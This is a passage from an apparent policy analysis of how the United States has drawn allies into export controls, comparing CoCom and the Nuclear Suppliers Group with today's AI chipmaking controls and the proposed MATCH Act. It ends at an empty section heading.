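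This weakens the fairness explanation but does not refute it. The high-return member in these groups got back 0.75 per token against 0.50 for the others, so no member would have paid for the good alone, and the differences in earnings were smaller than in Amsterdam. Some resentment still appeared, as high-return members received about 50 percent more punishment than the others despite contributing more (15.74 tokens against 12.93). The disagreement may matter only when the gap in benefits is large.

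*Covenants before the swords* (Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2020) describes an experiment on groups with unequal benefits, whose members could communicate, punish, or do both. Most groups that could communicate agreed on what each member would contribute, and the threat of punishment then discouraged members from breaking the agreement. Punishment seems to work better when it enforces an agreement than when members have not made one.

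### How states have brought partners into sanctions

Evidence on governments comes mostly from economic sanctions. Usually one state wants the sanctions most and has to persuade others to give up trade. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin examined nearly a hundred cases since 1945 and found that the leading state got more help when it bore heavy costs itself and when an international organisation had called on its members to take part.

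Martin attributes both findings to credibility. A partner that would rather keep trading joins only if the leader links the sanctions to something else the partner wants, and only if the partner believes the leader will follow through. A government that has already hurt its own exporters has more to lose if the effort fails, so its partners take its threats and promises more seriously. Members of an organisation risk more by refusing because they have other business there. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community banned Argentine imports at Britain's request. Italy and Ireland dropped out after a few weeks. Few of the other members had much interest in the islands, but they renewed the ban while also bargaining with Britain over farm prices and the Community's budget.

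The statistics have another possible explanation. A leader may bear heavy costs because a threat is grave, and its partners may join because they also see it as grave. Likewise, an organisation is more likely to call for sanctions that its members already support. Martin's case studies help because they trace the bargaining, but a few cases can't fully separate the explanations.

Earlier researchers had been puzzled that sanctions by many countries did not succeed more often than sanctions by one. In a 2000 article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, the American political scientist Daniel Drezner found that the main weakness was enforcement. Partners in informal coalitions tended to resume trade with the target, but coalitions backed by an international organisation held up better. Applied to second-order free riding, this suggests that a leader who has paid to bring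 state 4 in must expect to pay again to keep it there.

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that governments threaten adversaries more readily but get larger concessions from allies, because an ally worries less that giving way now will weaken it in a future conflict. State 1 may therefore have more success pressing state 4 than the two would have pressing the rival. This holds only as long as state 4 expects the alliance to last, and repeated threats may make it doubt that.

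### From students to governments

Reuben and Riedl thought some international groups resembled the ones in their experiment. They suggested that the United States and Britain, as likely targets of terrorism, gained enough from fighting it to contribute even if no one else did, while some continental European countries did not. But the experiment differs from chip controls in several ways that affect how far its result applies to them.

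The participants in Amsterdam earned €13.76 on average and played exactly ten rounds with strangers. Governments deal with each other indefinitely and have much more to lose, so a small state should give way more readily to a credible threat than a student who resents a fine. In the experiment, one punishment point did the same damage whoever assigned it, whereas a large economy can do far more harm to a small one than it suffers in return. A defecting producer may also have no reason to raise its contribution gradually, because if it alone can undo the denial, the others gain nothing from keeping up the pressure unless it stops selling altogether.

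Other differences make punishment harder for governments. Participants could not find out who had fined them, so they could not retaliate against that person. State 4 would know who had imposed the tariff and could respond with one of its own. Its ministers also answer to voters and companies that may see the penalty as bullying, so they may have reason to resist even when complying would be cheaper.

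Reuben and Riedl proposed a further experiment, closer to an alliance, in which members could vote on who was allowed to punish. They thought low-benefit members might respond better to the punishments that were still allowed. Martin and Drezner's findings on international organisations are consistent with this. State 1 may be able to pay for the whole penalty, but state 4 is more likely to accept it if the five have agreed beforehand what counts as a breach and how it will be punished.

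## How well did earlier supplier groups hold together?

Laboratory groups punished more effectively when they had first agreed on a rule. During the Cold War the United States helped set up two such agreements among suppliers. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, tried from 1949 to 1994 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975 and still active, restricts sales of equipment and materials that could help a country build nuclear weapons. In both groups governments gave up sales for shared safety, though each could have earned money by selling what the others withheld.

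### Aid, fear and the founding of CoCom

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), it probably never had a written agreement. Members met in secret and agreed unanimously on lists of goods to withhold, and each country enforced the lists through its own laws. CoCom could not punish anyone. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the listed goods but stayed outside to protect their neutrality. They cooperated informally, avoiding sales that would cause a serious confrontation with members.

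At first the United States could easily have paid for its allies' compliance. It gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, more than three times the value of all trade between Western and Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the Communist bloc. But the aid shrank as the trade grew, and by 1955 the aid was about $2.0 billion and the trade about $2.5 billion.

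No president ever cut off aid under the Act. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which calls for a group like CoCom to control chipmaking equipment, treats the Act as the threat that backed CoCom. The threat may have deterred some sales, but the Act also let the president continue aid when cutting it off would harm American security. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that Washington could approve an ally's sale as an exception to the lists and then cite CoCom's approval as grounds for continuing the aid.

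*Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) examines why the United States held back from coercing its allies. Officials in the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercion in 1950, but the State Department opposed it and prevailed. American officials also knew that Western Europe needed Eastern goods to recover from the war, and expected it to import $5–6 billion worth during the Marshall Plan.

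The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made a Soviet attack on Europe seem more likely, and European governments became more willing to restrict trade. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later. After the fighting stopped, Britain pressed for shorter lists, and in 1954 CoCom cut the total on all its lists from 474 items to 252. In return, Washington got the allies' tacit agreement to enforce the shorter lists better.

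American leadership therefore explains only part of the allies' compliance. The United States behaved much like a benevolent hegemon, but what the allies were willing to give up rose and fell with their fear of the Soviet Union. The two influences are hard to separate because American military aid to Western Europe also grew during the Korean War, from $37 million in 1950 to $2.9 billion in 1953.

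### How the veto worked

Every member had to agree before CoCom put a product on its lists, so the lists could be no stricter than the least willing government would accept. Once a product was listed, unanimity favoured stricter governments, because a single objection could block a sale. The objector was nearly always the United States, which opposed 30 of the 31 requests for exceptions that CoCom rejected in 1977. A government could still go ahead by invoking its national interest, but this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from CoCom and settled them privately.

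The value of exceptions still grew, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. From 1974 to 1977 CoCom rejected only 101 of about 5,300 requests. American companies made roughly 42 per cent of the requests but none of those rejected. This may not have been favouritism, because American officials screened their own companies' requests before sending them to CoCom. But the United States, which insisted most on the embargo, also asked for exceptions most often, largely because American companies led the world in computers.

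The allies resented this. CoCom's rules called for an answer to each request within 18 days, and the United States had the worst record of meeting the deadline. Some foreign businessmen suspected it of delaying their sales to help American competitors. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French company eventually won the contract.

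Mastanduno's later book, *Economic Containment*, links the decline of CoCom's embargo in this period to competition for exports and to "tactical linkage", Washington's habit of using trade to reward or punish Soviet behaviour on other matters. He puts more weight on how the leader uses its power than on how much it has. By the late 1970s the United States had lost the leverage that aid once gave it and was setting a poor example. Officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo still saw some use in CoCom, which gave Japan, for instance, a polite reason to refuse Chinese requests for strategic goods.

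### A pipeline and some propellers

The most serious quarrel between the United States and its CoCom partners concerned goods that CoCom had not agreed to control. In 1981 West European companies signed contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Reagan's administration opposed the pipeline because it would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Europe more dependent on Soviet gas. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from selling equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences, a measure similar to the later foreign direct product rule.

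Britain, France, Italy and West Germany insisted that their companies honour the contracts, and France ordered the subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors. Washington then cut offending companies off from American supplies. That hurt American exporters too, and Reagan lifted the ban in November in return for little more than joint studies of East–West trade. The gas was flowing by 1984.

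Washington weakened its threats by continuing to sell grain to the Soviet Union, as Stone and colleagues' comparison suggested. Four large allies also resisted together, so punishing them hurt the United States more than punishing one would have. The allies had never accepted the rule that Washington was punishing them for breaking.

Toshiba and Kongsberg, by contrast, broke a rule that their governments had accepted. Bown (2023) describes the case in *The Return of Export Controls*. In 1981 a Soviet importer, working through KGB agents and trading companies, asked a Toshiba subsidiary for machines that could shape submarine propellers. The subsidiary supplied them, and Kongsberg, a defence company owned by the Norwegian state, helped calibrate them. The new propellers made Soviet submarines much harder for the US Navy to track.

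The sale became public only in 1987. In the earlier example of two states that share the cost of denial, δ had to be at least 0.6 for honesty to be the better choice when cheating was discovered within a year. If discovery takes six years, as it did here, δ has to be at least 0.92. A government that expects to last might value the future that highly, but a sales manager with a target to meet probably doesn't.

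Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol and called for a ban on imports from both companies. Toshiba fired executives, hired lobbyists and apologised in dozens of American newspapers. Japanese courts fined it $15,000, when its annual revenues were $17 billion. Toshiba evidently feared losing American customers far more than it feared Japanese law.

Investigators then found that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell sensitive equipment to the Soviet Union. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* gives one reason such sales got through. When the rules were unclear, American companies tended to refuse an order or apply for approval, while foreign companies were more likely to ship the goods, particularly where governments spent little on enforcement. Sales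 could therefore go through without a government having chosen to allow them.

Congress passed penalties in 1988, but weakened them because the American armed forces bought from both companies, including Penguin missiles from Kongsberg. For future breaches, the law allowed import bans, exclusion from government contracts and lawsuits to recover the cost of repairing the military damage. Those costs could have been very large, since one estimate put the cost of new ways to track Soviet submarines at $8 billion. The law also removed many controls that only the United States applied.

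Bown points out that such heavy penalties make allies less willing to add products to the list, and under unanimity one refusal was enough to keep a product off. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and CoCom closed in 1994, before anyone found out how serious this problem was. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also requires unanimity among its 42 members, and one of them, Russia, has blocked updates to the control list since 2022.

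CoCom's achievements are hard to measure because its secrecy hid both the sales that members refused and many of the sales that got past its controls. One French official called CoCom a brake on technology transfer, which seems fair. It kept most of the industrial world to broadly similar rules for four decades, but it could not stop a determined buyer from obtaining particular machines.

### India's test and the nuclear suppliers

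The suppliers of nuclear technology included the Soviet Union, so an agreement among Western allies was not enough. Buyers could also play suppliers off against one another. India did this skilfully, as Gheorghe (2019) shows in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. It signed an agreement with France in 1951 to develop a reactor, and let other Western suppliers know that it had further offers. Britain, afraid of falling behind, provided a better design in 1955 and gave India more control over it. Canada then supplied a larger reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it and later the technology for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. India refused international inspections, and in May 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

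Meanwhile, other suppliers were offering similar technology elsewhere. France hoped to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell reactors to Brazil, along with plants for reprocessing and for enriching uranium, the other route to bomb fuel.

The same year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan started the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany joined only after pressure from Washington and Moscow. In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines that discouraged sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries without them and required inspections of any that members sold. Members could still compete to sell reactors, which can't produce bomb material without such plants.

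In Gheorghe's account, the United States combined a reward for the supplier with threats against the buyer to stop South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant. Under heavy American pressure, France agreed to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors that South Korea also wanted, and the United States threatened to stop financing the ones it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. This approach was affordable because the United States had only one French contract to worry about.

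Some sales went ahead. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil. In 1978 Romania bought French equipment for extracting plutonium, at a better price and with lighter inspections than an American company would have offered, and in 1985 it extracted a little. France did abandon its sale to Pakistan, but Pakistan was already building enrichment machines from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 but restored it in 1981, when it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan more than it wanted to punish Pakistan.

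After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had used foreign help for a secret nuclear weapons programme, the United States persuaded members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten its rules. The group grew to 48 members, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and China. Pakistan stayed outside and supplied enrichment technology to Iran and North Korea, but few other countries dared to buy from suppliers outside the group.

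Members have also bent the rules. In 2008 the United States led the group to exempt India from some of them, although India had never accepted inspection of all its nuclear sites. China has sold reactors to Pakistan. A larger group leaves fewer sellers outside but makes agreement harder. Members have been discussing India's admission since 2011. Gheorghe reports that the United States and Russia supported India, while China opposed it and favoured Pakistan.

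### Why the nuclear restrictions held as well as they did

Gheorghe attributes the spread of nuclear weapons largely to competition among suppliers. A buyer that invites four of ten sellers to bid can choose among 210 different groups of bidders, and the sellers lower their prices and relax their conditions to win the contract. Great powers have reason to restrain them by forming a cartel. In her theory, they succeed most easily when there is only one great power, and least easily when there are several that are intense rivals.

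The record broadly fits Gheorghe's argument. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014, seven did so by 1974, two more by 1990 and only one after that. But other things changed around the same time, including the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and its inspections. The early total also includes the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe doesn't list among the countries that the nuclear market helped. Some states that could have built a bomb may have lost interest. South Korea is better evidence, because it wanted reprocessing technology and gave up as its suppliers withdrew, though direct American threats also played a part.

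The suppliers restricted a narrow class of plants but not nuclear trade in general, and they kept competing to sell reactors. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* reports that Moscow overtook Washington as the leading supplier of civil nuclear technology after the Cold War, when the United States was the only superpower. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) argues that a state is more willing to sell the most sensitive technology when the buyer's weapons would constrain its rivals more than itself.

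The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the two superpowers disliked what nuclear proliferation was doing to their alliances, so they colluded to coerce the states that resisted. They could do this only because most states gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily, under a bargain that offered help with civilian nuclear power. The example from the previous section shows why the number of holdouts matters. If restraining one state costs 8 a year, state 1, which has 25 to spend, can restrain three but not four.

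Their evidence includes a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. In an ISSF review, the historian Leopoldo Nuti criticized them for paying too little attention to the wider context. He gave more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the rough balance between the superpowers' arsenals. Either way, the two rivals cooperated because both had something to lose. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned in January 2026 that growing rivalry among the great powers was weakening this cooperation.

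### What carries over to AI chips

| Feature | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments at the start | 7, then 15 by 1953 | 7 | 5 main producers |
| What the United States could withhold | Aid, then access to its market and technology | Reactor finance, technology and military protection | Technology, market access and military protection |
| Shared fear | Soviet attack | More states with nuclear weapons | China's military and AI power, though not equally |
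| The target | Outside the group, a modest customer | Many separate buyers, mostly small | Outside the group, a very large customer |
| Who makes the goods | Private and state-owned companies | Companies and state agencies | Mostly private companies |

Advanced chipmaking technology has at least as few suppliers as enrichment and reprocessing technology had in 1975. Like a reprocessing plant, which takes years to build, a large machine such as a lithography system should also be easy to track, because it needs regular service from its maker. Finished chips are more like the machine tools that reached the Soviet Union through trading companies, because a middleman can resell them.

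The United States also has great power over the other producers. Bell et al. (2023) include South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that it coerced or persuaded to abandon nuclear weapons programmes, and both still depend on it for their defence. But such dependence doesn't guarantee obedience, since Western Europe relied on American protection in 1982 and still built the pipeline.

CoCom's list was longest when the allies most feared their common enemy. No event like the Korean War has persuaded all the chip producers at once, and the Netherlands is much farther from China than it was from the Soviet army. By Kroenig's reasoning, a producer that feels little threatened by China's weapons will want a larger reward for refusing to sell. The Chinese market is also worth far more to sellers than the Soviet market was, and no one is offering the producers anything like the aid that Western Europe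 received in 1949.

China can also retaliate. Just Security describes Chinese rules issued in April 2026 that let the government forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A toolmaker could then be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. South Korea and Romania could not retaliate this way when they tried to buy nuclear technology in the 1970s.

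Private companies lead the development of AI chips, so governments depend on them to learn what a product can do and how quickly a rival could copy it. Those companies also have shareholders who want sales in China. In the 1970s the main suppliers to nuclear programmes included state bodies such as the French Atomic Energy Commission, which a government could direct more easily, although French officials were keen exporters themselves. But private rivalry can help enforcement. West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies watched for competitors who might be evading CoCom's rules. A toolmaker that has given up Chinese sales has the same reason to report a competitor that still sells there.

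CoCom also benefited from secrecy. West German officials believed that it would collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in public. Chip controls are published rules, and companies that lose sales can contest them openly.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had another advantage that chip controls lack. The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, helped to enforce the group's rules by joining Washington in pressing reluctant suppliers. China has no reason to help enforce controls aimed at itself. It might help enforce a restriction on AI that it also wanted, and then the five producers would no longer have to rely on Chinese factories falling behind.

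## Have the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan followed American chip controls?

Since 2019 the United States has written its own controls on sales to China and pressed the other four chip-producing states to adopt similar ones, but the five have never drawn up a common list as CoCom did. The other four now all restrict some sales. The Netherlands and Japan acted later than the United States and adopted less extensive controls, while South Korea came under American rules before it had equivalent ones of its own.

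### From one refused machine to the understanding of 2023

In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer just before it went through. It did so under heavy American pressure, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The government needed no new law because the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, already listed lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. ASML therefore needed an export licence for EUV, which the government could withhold.

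DUV machines were harder to control. The most advanced ones use light with a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres, and the Wassenaar list's definition covers only shorter wavelengths. The list's second test is based on the smallest feature a machine can print, but its formula does not account for repeated exposure, the method Chinese factories use to make advanced chips without EUV. Changing the list to cover these machines would have required the consent of every Wassenaar member, including Russia.

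On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China without waiting for other countries to act. It also required licences for 11 types of tool used only to make advanced chips, which it would normally refuse to Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed a licence to help those factories. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from a Washington think tank, gives two reasons for going first. Chinese companies were buying tools as fast as they could, and the United States wanted to show its allies that it would bear the costs it asked them to bear. The second reason fits Lisa Martin's finding that a state leading sanctions gets more help when it has already hurt its own exporters.

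The risk was backfilling, in which Dutch and Japanese companies would replace American suppliers in China. Nearly every Chinese chip factory uses American tools, and CSIS thought China might need decades to replace them on its own but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had previously had little reason to spend billions on competing in the types of tool that American companies dominate. A large Chinese market without American sellers might have given them a reason, and the new products could then have competed with American tools everywhere else.

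In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the American chip controls. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding", because they had yet to settle the details. No government published a text, probably to give China less reason to retaliate. People who knew the terms told CSIS that the agreement included limits on advanced lithography machines and a promise not to backfill. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, had warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

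Japan and the Netherlands announced their rules in March 2023. Japan's took effect in July and required licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool. The Dutch rules took effect in September and covered some DUV machines. The Dutch government relied on Article 9 of the European Union's export control regulation, which lets a member state control exports for reasons of public security, so it did not need the consent of the other members. CSIS had expected it to use a provision of the same regulation on goods that could help to make weapons of mass destruction.

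### What the Dutch and Japanese rules left open

Chinese factories used the months between the American rules and the allied ones to stock up on equipment. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites a Financial Times analysis of customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, against $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

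Not all of this was backfilling. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, so ASML's extra sales did not replace those of an American competitor. Its customers were buying early because they expected new rules. But the machines can make chips for many years, so the delay still weakened denial. Sales also continued after September 2023 because the Dutch rules covered only certain models. According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

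Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the US Senate in February 2023 that the understanding had other gaps. He said Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Unlike the United States with its Entity List, neither government would restrict sales to named Chinese companies, and neither would specially restrict supplies to Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking tools. Reuters reported that Japan, unlike the United States, would not presume that licences should be refused.

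Servicing may be the most important gap. American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. This gives a Chinese factory a reason to buy a Japanese etching tool over an American one, since the Japanese supplier can send engineers to maintain it. That is an opportunity for backfilling in the strict sense, because Japanese and American toolmakers compete. It is much less certain how many sales Tokyo Electron has gained this way.

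The allies have fewer legal powers than the United States, and none has a real equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. This limits their controls even when a government means them to work. In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing on several chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. A World Bank study found that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not prevent. Still, the allies can put individual products on a national control list, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023, so limited legal powers explain only part of the shortfall.

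### How Washington can reach a foreign company

The American government can order Applied Materials to stop selling, but the Dutch government regulates ASML and the Japanese government regulates Tokyo Electron. The foreign direct product rule gets around this by applying American law to the product. It can cover a foreign-made item if American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if the factory used equipment made with such technology or software.

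In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip, and it counted a chip as American if American machines were used to make it. CSIS points out that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world.

If a Japanese company wants to ship SMIC an etching tool containing a control chip from a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment, American law applies to the tool. The company needs a licence, which Washington will refuse. If it ships the tool anyway, the United States can fine it, seize its assets and cut it off from American technology. ASML would be vulnerable to losing American technology because the lasers in its DUV machines usually come from either Japan's Gigaphoton or Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns.

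The rule also reduces what a reluctant government can gain by refusing to adopt controls. In the earlier example, state 4 sells because refusing would give up sales worth 12 for a gain of 10. If the rule reliably stops state 4's companies from selling, state 4 loses the 12 and gets the 10 whatever its government decides. It might as well adopt its own controls, so that its own officials decide on the licences. The December 2024 rules encouraged this by exempting countries with controls that Washington accepted, including the Netherlands and Japan.

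The threat is more credible against some companies than others. Tokyo Electron has American competitors that could fill some of its orders, so the United States could punish it with tolerable harm to itself. But ASML is the only maker of the EUV machines that TSMC needs to produce Nvidia's processors. It said in October 2026 that its planned output would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*. Cutting off its American parts would delay machines that American companies and their suppliers are already waiting for. Washington would probably fine ASML or ban particular sales rather than cut it off completely.

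### Taiwan's and South Korea's own measures

Taiwan was the most willing of the four. Even before the understanding of January 2023, it had announced that it would support the foreign direct product rule under the October 2022 controls. It also restricts its companies and citizens from helping the Chinese chip industry, under rules separate from its export controls. CSIS describes it as a partial exception to the lack of China-wide controls on advanced chips among allies. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwan has its own reasons not to strengthen the Chinese chip industry.

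South Korea did not join the 2023 understanding. But its government has often used an industrial technology law to stop companies from transferring know-how to China when the transfer would harm South Korean competitiveness. These refusals protect SK hynix and Samsung as much as they restrict China, so they fit Sandler's joint product model.

Washington used a reward and a threat to bring South Korea closer. South Korean and Taiwanese companies own chip factories in China that depend on American tools. Shortly after October 2022 the Commerce Department gave them one-year authorisations to keep buying those tools. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said there would probably be a cap on how far those factories could advance. Since the companies needed new authorisations when the old ones expired, the United States could ask for something in return each time.

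In December 2024, the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools sold from South Korea itself. South Korea's memory makers therefore had to follow restrictions that their own government had not imposed. This mattered because those companies sell most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. CSIS thought South Korea might later be exempted if it adopted equivalent controls.

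| State | What it did largely for its own reasons | What it did under American pressure or rules | Where it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Used its own public security powers to write the 2023 rules | Blocked EUV sales in 2019; negotiated limits on some DUV machines in 2023 | Still lets ASML service machines in advanced Chinese factories |
| Japan | Drew up its own list of 23 tool types | Joined the 2023 understanding | No presumption of refusal; still allows servicing |
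| South Korea | Blocked technology transfers that threatened its own companies | Came under American rules on memory and tools in December 2024 | Had no equivalent controls when those rules appeared |
| Taiwan | Restricted help to China's chip industry; backed the American rule publicly | Its foundries must obey the American rule | No full equivalent of the Entity List |

The division between the second and third columns is rough. A government that expects pressure may act early and call the decision its own, and one that wants a control may welcome American pressure as an excuse. Japan, for example, welcomed CoCom's rules as an excuse for refusing Chinese requests.

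### What ASML and the others stand to lose

ASML, one of the main companies, publishes enough figures to show what it would give up, although newspapers quote several that seem to conflict. The shares below differ in what they include.

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15 per cent | Equipment only |
| 2024 | About 40 per cent | Equipment only |
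| 2025 | 29.1 per cent | All sales, including servicing |
| 2025 | 33 per cent | Probably equipment only |
| January to September 2026 | 19 per cent | All revenue |
| 2026, company forecast | About 20 per cent | All sales |

China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's 2025 sales, or about €9.52 billion, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which cites ASML's annual report. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 per cent. The two figures agree if the 33 per cent covers equipment alone. The Global Times figures imply total sales of about €32.7 billion. Subtracting the €8.19 billion that ASML earned worldwide from servicing and upgrades leaves about €24.5 billion for equipment, and 33 per cent of that is €8.1 billion. The remaining €1.4 billion of Chinese sales would then be servicing and upgrades, which is close to the $1 billion to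 $1.5 billion that people usually cite for ASML's service revenue in China.

By this calculation, a servicing ban alone would have cost ASML only 4 or 5 per cent of its 2025 sales. ChinaTalk's claim that servicing in China can bring in up to 25 per cent of an allied company's income looks much too high for ASML, since its servicing worldwide provided 25.1 per cent. A ban that also covered all equipment sales to China would cost far more, and IO+ reports an estimate of up to $9 billion.

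Even that figure probably overstates the loss in the next two years. If ASML can't meet demand in 2027 and 2028, it could sell at least some of the machines it withholds from China to other customers, although the AI boom may have created more demand for EUV machines than for the DUV models that China buys. The fall from 40 to about 20 per cent since 2024 also suggests that ASML can grow without China. But it doesn't show what will happen when the boom ends, or how much ASML would lose if Chinese customers had learned to manage without it.

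Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does and sells equipment there that American companies cannot, so Japan has at least as much reason to hesitate as the Netherlands. South Korea's stake is partly in memory sales and partly in its companies' factories in China. All four states also depend on the United States for protection, Japan and South Korea through defence treaties and the Netherlands through NATO. Taiwan has no such treaty and relies on American arms and possible American help, so it has more reason than the others not to disappoint Washington.

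### What the MATCH Act would require

By 2026 many members of Congress thought the allies had had enough time to follow American chip controls. In April they introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in both chambers, with sponsors from both parties. The Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets out two kinds of restriction.

The first covers tools. The government would have to refuse licences for sending certain equipment anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The list includes all immersion DUV machines, tools for the vertical connections that join stacked chips, some low-temperature etching tools and cobalt deposition equipment. Officials would then add any other chipmaking tool that uses American technology, unless producers in the four countries can meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand for it and chipmakers elsewhere are at least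 as willing to buy their version as the market leader's. The bill is thus meant to restrict only what China can't replace. It exempts foreign-owned factories already operating in China, including those of South Korean and Taiwanese companies.

The second covers customers. It would bar almost anything the United States can claim authority over from going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, or to any facility of five companies and their affiliates: SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. The same restriction would apply to Chinese toolmakers, and it would extend to repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that current American rules oblige officials to judge many subsidiaries one by one, while the bill would cover a new subsidiary automatically. It also reports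 that an amendment removed the blanket ban on low-temperature etching tools.

The allies would have a deadline to adopt controls with the same practical effect. The U.S. House's version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give them longer.

| Step after the bill becomes law | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify the tools and factories to cover | 60 days | 90 days |
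| Officials report to Congress on talks with allies | 90 days | 120 days |
| Deadline for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Expiry of the law | None | After five years |

If the president signed the Senate text at the end of December 2026, the allies would have until the end of May 2027, or the end of August with an extension. Under the House substitute, the latest possible deadline would be in late October 2027. Both versions allow an extension only if the ally is taking concrete steps that officials can verify.

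If an ally hasn't matched the controls by then, the Commerce Department must impose them on that country's products, either by claiming authority over the machines themselves or by restricting the American components that go into them. It must also require licences for servicing. The department may lift its controls if the ally later adopts equivalent ones, but must reimpose them within 60 days if the ally then weakens its own. An ally therefore has a continuing reason not to relax its rules, and can expect a quick response if it does. In Stone and colleagues' model, a shorter wait between the offence and the response is one of the main things an institution can provide.

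The Senate and House versions differ on timing and on whether the threat is automatic, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. Under the Senate text, American controls reach an ally only after officials certify that the ally hasn't acted, that they have exhausted diplomacy, that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that didn't want a dispute with the Dutch government could decide that it hadn't yet exhausted diplomacy. The House substitute applies the controls unless officials can certify that the allies have complied. The Senate version resembles the Battle Act of 1951, under which no president ever cut off aid.

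By early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two measures on finished AI chips. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the odds were good, but both chambers still had to vote on the final package. Negotiators had also softened the section on servicing, so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The Commerce Department could offer this permission to a cooperative ally, but it could also grant permission to avoid carrying out its threat to stop servicing.

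### How the Netherlands, Europe, Japan and China responded

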